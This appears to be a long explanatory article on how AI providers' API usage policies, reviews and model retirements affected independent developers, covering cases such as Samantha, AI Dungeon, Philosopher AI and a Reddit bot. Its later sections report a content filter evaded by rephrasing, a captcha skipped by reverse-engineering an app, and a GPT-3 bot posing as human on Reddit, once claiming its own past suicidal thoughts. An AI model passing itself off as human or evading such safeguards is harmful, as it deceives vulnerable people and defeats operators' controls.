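# Limits on Text Generation in AI Providers' API Terms, and What They Did to Independent Developers

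## How a product runs on a rented language model, and who can switch it off

Many chatbots, writing aids and text games run on a language model rented from another company, which sets the rules for its use. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. On 1 September 2021, the game designer Jason Rohrer posted an email in which OpenAI, the owner of the model GPT-3, cut off his chatbot Samantha. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that OpenAI had earlier given him the choice of diluting the project or closing it.

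OpenAI was the provider, the company that runs the model and sets the terms of access. Rohrer was a downstream developer, a person or company that builds a product on a provider's model. The people who talked to Samantha were end users, who use the developer's product and usually have no contract with the provider. The developer's software sends text to the model and receives text back through an API (application programming interface), usually for a fee per use. The developer's contract with the provider includes a usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses and which the provider can revise.

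### One request, step by step

Shortly before the cut-off, Rohrer explained on the programmers' podcast CodeNewbie how his site, Project December, worked. The path below is based on his account for the developer's side and on OpenAI's documentation from late 2026 for the provider's side, which includes some checks that OpenAI added only with GPT-5.

1. An end user types a line to the chatbot on the developer's website. Nothing has reached the provider yet, and the developer alone decides who may type and how much. In OpenAI's *Safety best practices* the company advises developers to make people log in, to cap the length of what they enter and, where it suits the product, to offer a menu in place of a free text box.

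2. The developer's server wraps that line in a prompt, the text that the model is to continue. Rohrer's prompts held a short description of the character, one sample of its speech, and as much of the conversation so far as would fit, because the model remembers nothing that the server does not send again. OpenAI charged for the words going in as well as the words coming out, so a long chat made even a short reply expensive.

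3. The request arrives at the provider with a key, a secret code that identifies the paying account. The provider counts it against that account's rate limits, which are caps on requests and on tokens (words or pieces of words) per minute. Above the cap the server gets an error where it expected a reply. OpenAI sets these limits for a whole organisation or project and adds a monthly ceiling on usage; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also sets its limits by organisation. Traffic that climbs too fast can trigger an error even below OpenAI's caps, which matters to a small product that has just become famous.

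4. A content filter examines the request. This is software that labels text as acceptable or not, and may block it. If an organisation repeatedly sends GPT-5 requests that score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests go on past a deadline, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model.

5. The model writes the reply. It gives each of roughly 50,000 possible next words a weight, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that word added. All this supposes that the model is still there. The provider can withdraw it, and after the shutdown date the API refuses requests for it.

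6. The provider may hold the reply back while it runs further checks. If the text fails them, the end user sees nothing.

7. The developer's server receives the text, applies rules of its own and displays the result. Rohrer's code threw out any reply in which Samantha merely repeated her last line or the user's.

Filters sometimes flag acceptable text by mistake. A developer who repeatedly gets these false positives can write to OpenAI's support staff with the error message, the time and the request's ID. But if OpenAI has blocked an individual end user, the company says it cannot currently unblock them.

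A provider can suspend a developer's access while a matter is unresolved or terminate the contract, and either can shut down an entire product because of what one user typed. OpenAI lets developers attach a safety identifier, a scrambled user ID, to each request so that it can block one user without cutting off the rest. The identifier is optional, but if traffic to certain models looks like suspicious hacking activity and carries no identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the whole organisation's access. These automatic measures mainly concern biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A companion chatbot like Samantha would more likely run into trouble under the usage policy.

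### Why OpenAI rented out GPT-3 and did not publish it

OpenAI had handled its previous model, GPT-2, differently, publishing it in stages. In February 2019 it announced four sizes but released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever has the file of weights has the model.) According to the company's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

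During those nine months, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers and monitored online forums where it expected misuse to surface. It found no direct misuse in public, but it did find people discussing misuse, most of whom had little technical understanding. According to the report, such monitoring could easily miss governments and skilled criminals.

A staged release only delays the maker's loss of control over a model. By the end of its staged release, GPT-2 was an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's continuing permission. The maker cannot recall those files. A maker can also lose control earlier than planned. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its maker, Stability AI, first offered it as a hosted service. Students at two universities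 replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, at first to a limited group of testers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used the published files, but smaller firms could afford to rent access. And an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse, while with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI revised the post that September, but coverage of the launch had already included all three reasons. VentureBeat quoted the argument about misuse, and ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* covered revenue and running costs.

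Running costs were substantial, but they do not explain why OpenAI kept the weights to itself. Rohrer estimated that GPT-2 alone needed a graphics card costing $7,000 to $10,000, and his site used up customers' credits six times as fast when they talked to GPT-3. OpenAI could still have published the weights and rented out the model in competition with other hosting companies. Revenue and control over misuse are the reasons that require only OpenAI to hold the weights. When OpenAI (2024) recounted this history to a US government agency that was considering policy on open models, it quoted those two reasons and left out the running costs.

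OpenAI wrote in the same submission that its control over its models had let it work with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. This is the company's own version of events, given to officials whose decision it wanted to influence. But it is hard to dispute that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI would have had no accounts to close. OpenAI's position has since softened, partly for commercial reasons. In 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed its lead, OpenAI turned back towards open-weight models, and Fortune (2025) recalled its chief executive's admission that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the question.

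The dispute with developers grows out of the argument about misuse. OpenAI promised that it could adjust access to the model in response to misuse, and in most of these products the access belongs to the developer. OpenAI can therefore end a product even when its developer has misused nothing. It said at the start that it would terminate access for harmful uses and also for applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users", so a developer could lose the model because of what a product's users might do. To catch such products early, OpenAI required a production review, in which it checked a product before the developer could release it to the public. Reviewers asked, among other things, how open-ended the application was, meaning how far it let people generate large amounts of customizable text from any prompt with little friction.

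OpenAI had reason to worry about this. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues noted that GPT-2 was hard to steer without close human attention, which gave people an incentive to build a "public-facing API for producing synthetic text at scale". Such a tool would let people with no skills misuse the model. A developer who puts an unrestricted text box in front of GPT-3 has built something close to it.

The developer's grievance is just as easy to understand. Economists use the term "hold-up" for the risk that a partner changes the terms after you have made an investment you cannot move elsewhere. Rohrer had worked out many small adjustments to keep GPT-3 in character. He could reuse some of that work with other models, and he had already connected GPT-J, an open-weight model, to his site. But without GPT-3, Samantha had to run on weaker and less convincing models, according to Futurism's *OpenAI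 Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). A fallback supplier, whose model a product can switch to if the first is withdrawn, helps only to the extent that its model is good enough.

### Four ways to lose a model

People use the word "shutdown" for four different events, and what a developer can do depends on which one has happened.

In a rule change, the provider rewrites its usage policy, and a product that complied last week is now in breach. In enforcement, the provider applies an existing rule to a product it had overlooked or tolerated. Rohrer's case was enforcement by his own account, since he told the podcast that Project December had got as far as it did by "flying under OpenAI's radar". Either way, the developer can usually keep the model by changing the product, if the changed product is still worth having. The distinction between the two isn't always clear, because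 OpenAI warns that its criteria for enforcing safety checks may change with new models and new patterns of use, so a rule can become stricter while its wording stays the same.

Providers retire models regardless of anyone's conduct. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) attributes retirement to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. Retirement also comes with the most notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster removal, but it may retire preview versions with as little as two weeks' notice. By comparison, a developer usually has seven days after a safety warning.

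Even so, the promises have exceptions. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December 2026. It gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and someone on the OpenAI developer community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Judging by the dates, the complaint looks fair, unless OpenAI classes those models as variants or is relying on its exception for safety and compliance. Developers who have fine-tuned a model, training it further on their own examples, lose their version on the same day as the original.

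The remaining event is a commercial refusal to supply, in which the provider stops selling to a particular customer, even if the customer has broken no rule. In June 2025 the coding tool Windsurf lost nearly all its direct capacity for Anthropic's Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf had been willing to pay for the capacity. It removed the models for free users who did not have their own Anthropic key, looked for capacity from other hosts, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute.

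News had just emerged that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited a shortage of computing power (The Decoder, 2025). By mid-July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model. Windsurf survived because it already offered several models. Changing the product to comply with a usage policy would not have helped, because Anthropic objected to the prospective owner.

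### The evidence, and who supplied it

The sections that follow draw on several kinds of evidence. Usage policies and contracts establish what a provider may do, but not how often it does it. Companies also revise these pages in place, so it can be hard to tell when an old rule applied. Tests of content filters give error rates only for the version and texts tested. Statutes show what a developer could claim, but not whether anyone has claimed it and won. Economic theory can explain why dependence on one supplier is costly, but it doesn't prove that a given provider exploited that dependence.

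The case histories have the most serious weakness, because they come mostly from developers who chose to speak to the press. There is little record of those who quietly complied or gave up. Rohrer emailed a reporter who had covered his work before, which led to the newspaper story that made Samantha famous. OpenAI did not respond when The Register later asked for its side. Futurism then retold The Register's article, so the two reports rest on one interview with one party. Futurism also dates the newspaper story to July 2020, a couple of months before the conversations that story describes.

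## The written rules on open-ended text generation, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI published its rules and dated most of its changes, so there is no need to rely on one party's memory of them. The test of open-endedness comes from OpenAI's API FAQ as it stood on 18 September 2020: "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts". OpenAI considered applications that allowed this especially prone to misuse.

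The definition concerns a product's form. A site that writes sonnets and a site that writes propaganda are equally open-ended if both accept any prompt and return as much text as the user likes. OpenAI had a sound reason to judge by form, because before a launch it could see what sort of prompts a product accepted and how much text it returned, but not what users would later type. However, friction, volume, customizability and freedom of prompting are matters of degree, and the definition sets no threshold for any of them, so developers could not measure their own products against it.

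The unflattering description also fit OpenAI's own product, which the same page advertised as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface that people could try on virtually any task in English. A developer who offered the public that same generality had built the kind of product OpenAI trusted least.

OpenAI did not ban open-ended text generation products outright in 2020, but it called open-endedness "one key factor" in its production review. It asked five questions: whether it currently supported the use, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. Presumably a very open-ended tool could pass if it served a dozen employees of one firm, but would fail if it were on a public website.

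The FAQ also listed seven kinds of constraint that could make a generative product safer. OpenAI did not explain which misuse each was meant to address or how it would burden honest developers. The pairings below are inferences from how each constraint works.

| Constraint | Misuse it hinders | Product it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Bots that post unattended | Live chatbots and games, where no editor can stand between the model and the reader |
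| Restrictions on who may use it | Anonymous bulk use; abusers who come back after a ban | Free demos and sites without a login |
| Post-processing of outputs | Text that is ready to publish as it stands | Tools that people pay for because the text is finished |
| Content filtering | Hateful, sexual or violent text | Fiction, and any tool that deals with grim subjects |
| Limits on input and output length | Whole fake articles at the press of a button | Long-form writing tools and summarizers |
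| Active monitoring | Abuse that shows only across many requests | Diaries, companions and other private products |
| Limits on topic | Use of a narrow product as a free general-purpose model | General assistants and free-form story games |

The low price of generating text helps explain the length limits. On a form that developers later had to fill in, OpenAI put the cost of a million tokens from davinci, a GPT-3 model, at roughly $60. A thousand articles of 500 tokens each would therefore have cost about $30, plus the cost of the prompts, which is too little to deter anyone running a propaganda campaign. A length cap makes such a campaign somewhat harder, though a patient user can still stitch short pieces together.

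### Approval before launch

By 2021 every product had to pass OpenAI's review. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for programmers, Steve Tingiris (2021) wrote that OpenAI judged each application case by case, and that the only way to find out whether it would allow one was to go through the review. He advised programmers to read the guidelines carefully before investing much time.

According to Packt's *Going live*, part of the same guide, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served the model's output to more than five people, including the developer's own colleagues, so even a private trial with six friends needed approval. If a developer went ahead without it, OpenAI could revoke the API key immediately and without warning, and could also block the account permanently. The chapter on launching in Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* adds that the approval process helped both OpenAI and the developer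 plan for the computing capacity a new product would need.

OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 in March of that year and that the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. That is too much text for people to read, which is a practical argument for inspecting a product's design once, before launch. The announcement also said that tens of thousands of developers were on the platform, but OpenAI did not say how many of them had applied and failed.

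OpenAI set out what it would approve in a document called the use-case guidelines. Developers quoted passages from it in questions on the company's forum, and these passages include figures that are no longer in the current policy. For tools that wrote or edited articles, OpenAI asked developers to limit the user's input to about 50 tokens, or some 200 characters, not counting the hidden instructions that the developer added to the user's words. OpenAI generally did not permit tools that produced a paragraph or more, unless the text had such a specific structure that nobody could repurpose it for ordinary articles, as with recipes, cover letters and song lyrics. A tool could write opening paragraphs for blog posts, as long as it could not write a paragraph on any topic the user chose.

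Summarizers had a different cap. In the thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted a passage in which OpenAI said it sometimes approved summarizers that took in at most a paragraph, or 150 tokens, and used its content filter to exclude text labeled "unsafe". The developer asked whether the 150 tokens applied to each call or to everything the user supplied, and after some replies concluded that splitting a 600-token text into four calls might be acceptable. If that was right, the cap hindered developers who didn't split their input more than it limited the total amount of text they could summarize.

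These forum quotations establish that the caps existed but not how long each one lasted. Developers did take them seriously. When a customer posting as Dancing_Monkey (2021) asked a copywriting tool's founder for whole blog posts, the founder answered that writing those with GPT-3 went against OpenAI's terms. (The tool also fixed the length of everything it wrote, but the founder put that down to the economics of a discount offer.)

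### Tweets, posts and books

A tweet fits under any length cap, so OpenAI dealt with social media by banning the generators themselves. The earliest entry in the changelog at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), dated 26 February 2021, is "Clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". A GPT-3 tweet generator had already caused a public row by then. The word "clarified" implies that OpenAI thought it had already forbidden such tools, and several later entries use the same word or a similar one. OpenAI writes the changelog itself, and a developer cannot tell from such an entry whether the rule is new or restated.

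It was unclear exactly what the ban covered. In *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a developer understood that OpenAI forbade generating text for users to copy and paste into social media, and asked about a writing aid that would make suggestions as people typed. The answer was that a tool that made users supply the raw material probably respected the intent of the terms. That reading is reasonable, but it was only an opinion, and a developer who relied on it would still have had to persuade a reviewer.

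OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy*, which dates from the time of the reviews, required developers to get approval before they began building an application related to social media. Developers could show the idea at a hackathon or to investors if they made clear that OpenAI had not yet approved it. People who posted their own GPT-3 output had to check each piece by hand and label it as AI-generated.

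OpenAI's rules were less strict for books. An author could publish a novel or story collection written partly with the API under their own name, provided they explained the model's role in a foreword or similar place. OpenAI therefore accepted long generated fiction when a named person took responsibility for it, but was much warier of products that would let anyone generate such fiction.

### A story writer goes through the review

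Suppose a developer in 2021 builds a website where the user types any opening, GPT-3 continues the story for a page, and the two take turns for as long as the user likes. The developer fills in the pre-launch form.

OpenAI asked for a product description of no more than five lines, a usage estimate, the maximum input and output lengths, the kinds of people who would use the product, and its safeguards. It also asked for a video of the product in use, with at most two minutes for each feature. The video had to show several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate.

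A story-writing app already has trouble with the first of the five review questions, which is whether OpenAI supports the use. Unlike a recipe, a story has no fixed structure, and it runs well past a paragraph. The app is also about as open-ended as a product can be. If a user types the opening of a news report about a poisoned reservoir, the software will continue it in the same style, as it would any story. The developer must also submit a video, and is invited to show this behavior in it.

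Fiction apps also carried a risk of rejection, because fiction often contains material that filters flag. In the thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, the developer of a storytelling app worried that its fantasy violence would get it rejected, and wanted to find out before building it. The developer eventually learned that OpenAI's support staff would answer such questions by email, and posted the address for others searching the forum for the same answer.

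The developer in the example could now use the form to negotiate. It had room to justify lengths above the default limits, and it suggested safeguards to describe, such as rate limits, filtering, human review and narrower prompts. Suppose the developer replaces the free opening with a menu of genres and a 50-token description of the hero, cuts each instalment to a few sentences, requires users to log in, and has them choose between two continuations before the story moves on. These changes improve the application on every question. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

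This product might well pass, but it is closer to a picture book with choices than to a writing partner. A school might prefer it, but a novelist who wanted help with a chapter would have no use for it.

AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, kept its free-text box but limited players' access to the model. On 2 August 2020 its developer, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), disclosed that the older GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any prompt a player had made up, to prevent "backdoor access to the OpenAI API". This affected players who wrote their own openings as well as people trying to get free essays from GPT-3. The game also fed the model only about the last thousand tokens of the story and cut its replies off at certain points.

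The sample program in Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* is at the other extreme. It answered questions only from a file of answers the developer supplied. The author judged that it belonged to the class of applications OpenAI called "Almost-always approvable", though even then approval was not guaranteed.

In an account of its safety work, OpenAI gave long-form generation as an example of a novel use that it was piloting with a small number of customers to learn under what conditions it could be safe. This was a sensible approach, but it also let a few chosen firms try a kind of product that the guidelines generally closed to everyone else.

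### The quarrel over chatbots

OpenAI wanted a chatbot to have a clear business use or some other definite value to the user, and it barred certain subjects of conversation, including what the guidelines called non-platonic responses. The objection to open-ended companions was that people might become attached to them, misuse them or turn to them for medical and legal advice. According to the guidelines quoted in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, developers did not have to name OpenAI or GPT-3 in their products, but they had to make sure users knew that no person had written the text.

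In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one developer called the changes to these restrictions arbitrary and complained that "half way into development your application could no longer be allowed". The developer said this had just happened to their own team.

The reply, which seems to come from OpenAI's side, quoted the company's documentation on risk. A chatbot might give false information to someone in a medical emergency, encourage contempt for a group of people, push a user towards gambling or self-harm, or incite violence. If it controlled machinery, it might cause physical damage. The guidelines limited chatbots to a clear purpose to reduce these risks.

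The developer was not satisfied, arguing that a character inside a game gives no one medical information and that any violence it talks about is part of the game, yet OpenAI barred these topics in every setting. None of the listed risks explained the ban on non-platonic replies, which the developer attributed to fear of bad publicity.

The first objection is good, because most of the listed harms depend on what the user believes and what the chatbot connects to, and a ban by topic ignores both. The second is weaker, because OpenAI did have a reason, the danger of attachment, even though the reply left it out. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment, but the thread contains no evidence either way.

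Another developer then described a general-knowledge chatbot that their team had built, as an experiment, without the content filter. It gave good advice on what to see in Hawaii, but when asked whether two racist words were racist, it repeatedly answered that they were not. The story supports OpenAI's claim that an unsupervised chatbot can do harm, but it is a better argument for requiring the filter than for forbidding a game character to flirt.

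The complaint does not specify which rule affected the half-built product or when it changed, so we cannot tell whether OpenAI added a restriction or the team had misread an existing one. Either way, the team bore the loss, because developers could get approval only after doing the work.

### AI21's alternative

OpenAI could have managed without requiring approval in advance. AI21, an Israeli company that sold access to its own language models, let developers release applications to the public without additional approval if they followed its rules. Its *Usage Guidelines* addressed many of the same concerns with numerical limits.

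A bot could not post automatically to any public website or platform where more than 100 people might see the text. A bot for a seven-person office channel was allowed, a Twitter bot needed a human to check each tweet, and a customer-service bot could talk to any number of people one at a time. An application with more than 100 users a month had to let them report harmful text, and the developer had to deal with the reports. The first person to see the text had to know that a machine had written it, but could then present it as their own.

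AI21 also had a rule aimed at open-endedness. The developer, not the user, had to supply at least 60 characters of every prompt, about ten words, and that text had to steer the model towards the product's function. The rule resembled OpenAI's topic limits, but a developer could check it by counting. It was also easy to satisfy in form only, with a line such as "Continue the following text in clear and correct English prose", which is long enough but constrains almost nothing.

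Under these rules, the story writer could have launched the same day and would have needed a reporting button only once it had more than 100 users a month. But its developer would not have known in advance whether AI21 accepted the design, and the company reserved the right to limit or suspend access at any time if it believed that a developer had broken the rules. OpenAI's review delayed a launch and could prevent it, but a developer who passed knew that someone at OpenAI had looked at the product.

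### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI moved towards AI21's position over the next two years. It first added detail to its rules, with requirements for case-by-case uses on 12 March 2021 and material on code generation that August. It changed direction in November. The changelog lists "content guidelines" from 15 November, and three days later OpenAI abolished the waiting list for GPT-3 and published the categories of text that users must not knowingly generate: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware (OpenAI, 2021).

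A list of forbidden content concerns what the text contains, whereas the test of open-endedness had concerned how freely people could produce it. OpenAI banned all adult content, including ordinary love scenes, explaining that its system could not yet reliably tell harmful use from acceptable use. It said it hoped to relax the ban for some categories as its filters improved.

The older concern persisted for a time. OpenAI renamed its document "Usage guidelines" that same November, and in the thread *Questions on Usage Guidelines* a developer quoted a rule against letting end users enter custom prompts. OpenAI did not want users to have anything like its own Playground, a web page where developers could type any text and see how the model continued it. The developer had planned a document editor with free prompting and asked whether the rule prohibited it. On a plain reading, it did. A user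 could type "artificial intelligence" into a box for blog titles, but not an instruction to write a blog title about artificial intelligence.

During 2022 OpenAI phased out its requirement that developers wait for approval of their applications. It simplified the rules for copywriting and article tools on 19 January, reworked the document as "App Review" on 9 March and sorted applications into categories on 7 June. From 25 October developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer, provided they complied with the policies. On 9 November OpenAI also dropped the registration requirement and said it would monitor for violations using automated and manual methods.

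Three weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was an open-ended application under the 2020 definition and, for a time, the most popular one in the world. After that, it would have been hard to justify telling developers that a free text box was too dangerous for the public.

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its use-case and content policies into one, with more specific restrictions for industries it considered high-risk. It split the rules again in January 2024. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Brice Bai, 2024) describes three lists, one universal and the others for particular services, such as the store where people offered customized versions of ChatGPT. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI went back to a single set of rules for all its products.

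OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) do not limit the length of a text or how open-ended a prompt can be. They also no longer include a general ban on adult content, although they keep rules on minors, sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. They still forbid spam, deception and political campaigning. Human review, which OpenAI could once make a condition of launch, is now mostly advice. OpenAI's safety guidance recommends it "wherever possible", and the policies require it for automated decisions in sensitive areas such as housing, employment and credit.

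On paper, this is a great improvement for the story writer. How much it improved in practice depends on enforcement. Providers may have left a strict rule unused for years or closed hundreds of accounts under a mild one. The policy texts contain no enforcement figures, and the changelog lists only changes of wording, with no count of applications refused, warnings sent or keys revoked.

The appendix to *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) includes a warning that OpenAI sent to researchers who had been generating political speeches. The company told them that their requests broke its rule on political campaigning or lobbying, and that it might suspend their access if they did not fix the problem within three calendar days. The researchers were generating the speeches to study them, which is neither campaigning nor lobbying. The email shows that OpenAI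 enforced this rule at least once, against a project of modest size and perhaps mistakenly, but it cannot be used to estimate how often OpenAI did so.

### Approval returns for intermediaries

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would again require prior approval, this time for platforms that act as intermediaries for its models and any other service that gives outsiders direct access to them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) requires the operators of these services to obtain its review and approval first. The rule does not apply to an application just because it uses OpenAI's models to power its own features. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirmed that the change took effect on 20 November, thirty days after publication, and that existing agreements continue to apply.

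OpenAI's examples of intermediaries are model routers, which pass each request to one of several models, and AI gateways, which sit between a customer's software and the models and manage the traffic. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved intermediaries must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate their enforcement. The stated aim is to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach the models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its wording in the same month to clarify which people and businesses fall under its regional restrictions, effective 12 November.

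The safety argument resembles the one from 2020. If a reseller sends its customers' requests through its own account, OpenAI may not be able to tell one abusive customer from thousands of innocent ones, and an abuser banned by one reseller can move to another.

Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, points to commercial motives as well. It compares the resellers to outlaws whom the emperor pardons to control them. Some resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. The article cites an audit in which resold models performed up to 47.21% worse than OpenAI's own API, and 45.83% of fingerprinting tests failed to confirm the model's identity. It predicts particular trouble for b.ai, the reseller of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which can hardly investigate its customers because it lets them log in and pay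 anonymously. The review may also protect large, compliant routers such as OpenRouter from new competitors, according to the article.

The motives are compatible, and the policy text doesn't show how much each one mattered. The rule matters even to small developers who resell nothing. A router is an easy way to keep a fallback supplier, since the product can switch models without new code, and OpenAI now decides which routers may offer its models.

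In the same update, OpenAI also forbids using its models or their outputs to prepare training material for a model intended as a substitute for its own, unless an agreement allows it. OpenAI calls this a clarification of existing restrictions. A developer who has saved a year of good GPT-written stories may not use them to train an open-weight replacement.

The story writer should need no approval because it is an application with its own features. But a site that forwards whatever the user types to a model of the user's choice, under the site's own logo, is hard to distinguish from a gateway. Under OpenAI's exemption, an application does not need approval "solely" because it integrates a model, but the policy contains no test for when access becomes direct.

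## Products exposed by outsiders: a tweet generator, Philosopher AI and a talking teddy bear

Thoughts, a web page that generated tweets, caused a public row before OpenAI banned such tools. Sushant Kumar had put it online within weeks of the GPT-3 API's launch. A visitor typed one word and GPT-3 wrote a tweet about it. On 18 July 2020 Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, posted what the page had returned for "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust". He called GPT-3 surprising and creative but unsafe because of its harmful biases, and wanted more progress on responsible AI before anyone put such models into products. AIhub preserved Pesenti's tweet in a collection of early reactions to the model.

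A one-word prompt leaves the opinion, tone and target up to the model. Janelle Shane, who tested GPT-3 for her humour blog, warned developers three weeks later not to build an app that generated GPT-3 text about people's names if some of those people would not enjoy it. She removed the worst results by hand before posting her own experiments, but a page that answers strangers automatically has nobody to remove them.

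Pesenti did not say how many tweets he had generated before he chose these, so his post proves that Thoughts could produce such text but not how often. Others had similar trouble with GPT-3 that August, including Abubakar Abid, who found it hard to get any text about Muslims that did not involve violence. The fault was therefore mostly in the model. But OpenAI was letting only selected testers use GPT-3 directly, and a free public page was the easiest place for anyone else to try it.

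There is very little record of what happened to Thoughts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 222* contains only one report, Pesenti's tweet, and does not establish whether OpenAI paused Kumar's access. OpenAI's known response was general and did not mention Kumar's page. Ten weeks after the tweet, it told Vanian (2020), in *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic*, that bias and toxicity were a hard problem for the whole industry, that it had recently updated its API FAQ to address them, and that gated access was an effective preventive measure. By then, the FAQ contained the definition of open-endedness, which fits Thoughts closely.

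### Philosopher AI and its forbidden subjects

Murat Ayfer, a programmer in Vancouver, built Philosopher AI to learn what GPT-3 could do and to show the public. Users entered anything from a few words to a few sentences, and the free site returned a short essay. Ayfer told Tech Monitor (2020) that by early September 2020 people had entered 850,000 queries and the site had generated about 613 million characters.

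OpenAI was about to charge for GPT-3, at $400 for ten million tokens on one of its plans. At roughly four characters to a token, the site's output came to about 153 million tokens, or $6,000. Ayfer tripled the figure to nearly $18,000 to account for the prompts his software sent in the background. That is about two cents a query, which most users could afford, but a hobbyist paying for 850,000 queries might not be able to. He was considering ways to charge users, and said the prices would make sense only if they paid.

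Ayfer knew that GPT-3 could be offensive and had given the site a content filter, which refused certain subjects with a polite notice. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s bigotry is exactly why devs shouldn’t use the internet* (24 September 2020) describes the filter as erratic. It blocked almost anything containing the word "black", even questions about the color. The site refused to say how America might heal its racial divide but gave a racist answer to "how do we end racism?" It also refused "gay people" but responded to "is it good to be queer?" with bigotry.

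Ayfer seems to have been repairing the filter while the reporters were testing it. They asked "what is a transsexual?" twice, and got an offensive essay the first time and a refusal the second. The question about being queer still got through. This is a common problem with blocking by subject, since users can get past the filter with any phrasing the developer didn't think of.

Vinay Prabhu, a data scientist, asked Philosopher AI what ailed modern feminism, critical race theory and leftist politics, questions that presuppose something is wrong. According to Strickland's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Speaks! (Kindly Disregard Toxic Language)*, he needed only two or three attempts to get something deeply offensive, although the site sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question. A friend of his, an AI researcher, posted the site's essay on what ailed Ethiopia, which suggested that the country's problems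 might come from having a mostly black population. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 356* dates the episode to 15 September.

After the outcry, Ayfer extended the filter to more prompts and added a way for users to report offensive answers. He argued that a philosophy toy was a "relatively harmless context" for such mistakes, and that it was better to make them early. Shane, by contrast, concluded from the Ethiopia essay that perhaps nobody should build an app that needs human supervision to keep it from producing such text.

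Ayfer's defense is reasonable for readers who came to the site to see what a program would write. It doesn't apply when the text appears elsewhere under a person's name, as it did within weeks.

### How a six-paragraph cap exposed a bot on Reddit

In the autumn of 2020 an account called thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users. Its replies were long and suspiciously quick, sometimes appearing within a minute of the question, according to Gizmodo Australia. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) put the rate at a post a minute. The account cannot have kept that up, because it left hundreds of posts, and a post a minute would have produced about 10,000 in a week.

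The writer Philip Winston thought the posts read like GPT-3 and said so on a Reddit forum about the model. Readers there noticed that the answers tended to be six paragraphs long. Someone answering hundreds of questions by hand would vary the length more, so the pattern pointed to a machine, and in particular to Philosopher AI, which capped its essays at six paragraphs. A comment about the monster Cthulhu also had the label "Phil. AI:" in the middle of the text.

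A user called Wiskkey told Ayfer, who confirmed that the posts came from his product and wrote that "the bot detection seems to be broken". The site relied on a captcha to block bots. Ayfer later explained that someone had reverse-engineered the site's iPhone app and found a way to skip the captcha. Presumably the server accepted any request that appeared to come from the app, so a program that imitated the app never had to solve one.

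OpenAI would have had trouble spotting the bot by volume alone, because the bot's requests came in under Ayfer's key, mixed with those of his other users. The API had been open for about twelve weeks when Ayfer reported 850,000 queries, an average of 10,000 a day or more. A bot that made a request every minute would have added only 1,440 a day.

Much of what thegentlemetre posted was harmless, including its most popular story, about a colony of people living in elevator shafts. Other posts promoted conspiracy theories. When someone asked formerly suicidal users for advice, the bot wrote that it had had suicidal thoughts and credited its parents and teachers with saving it. The reply had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt responses when The Next Web saw it. The Independent reported in *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* that the bot went undetected for more than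 a week, but Gizmodo Australia found plenty of threads in which users had called it a bot.

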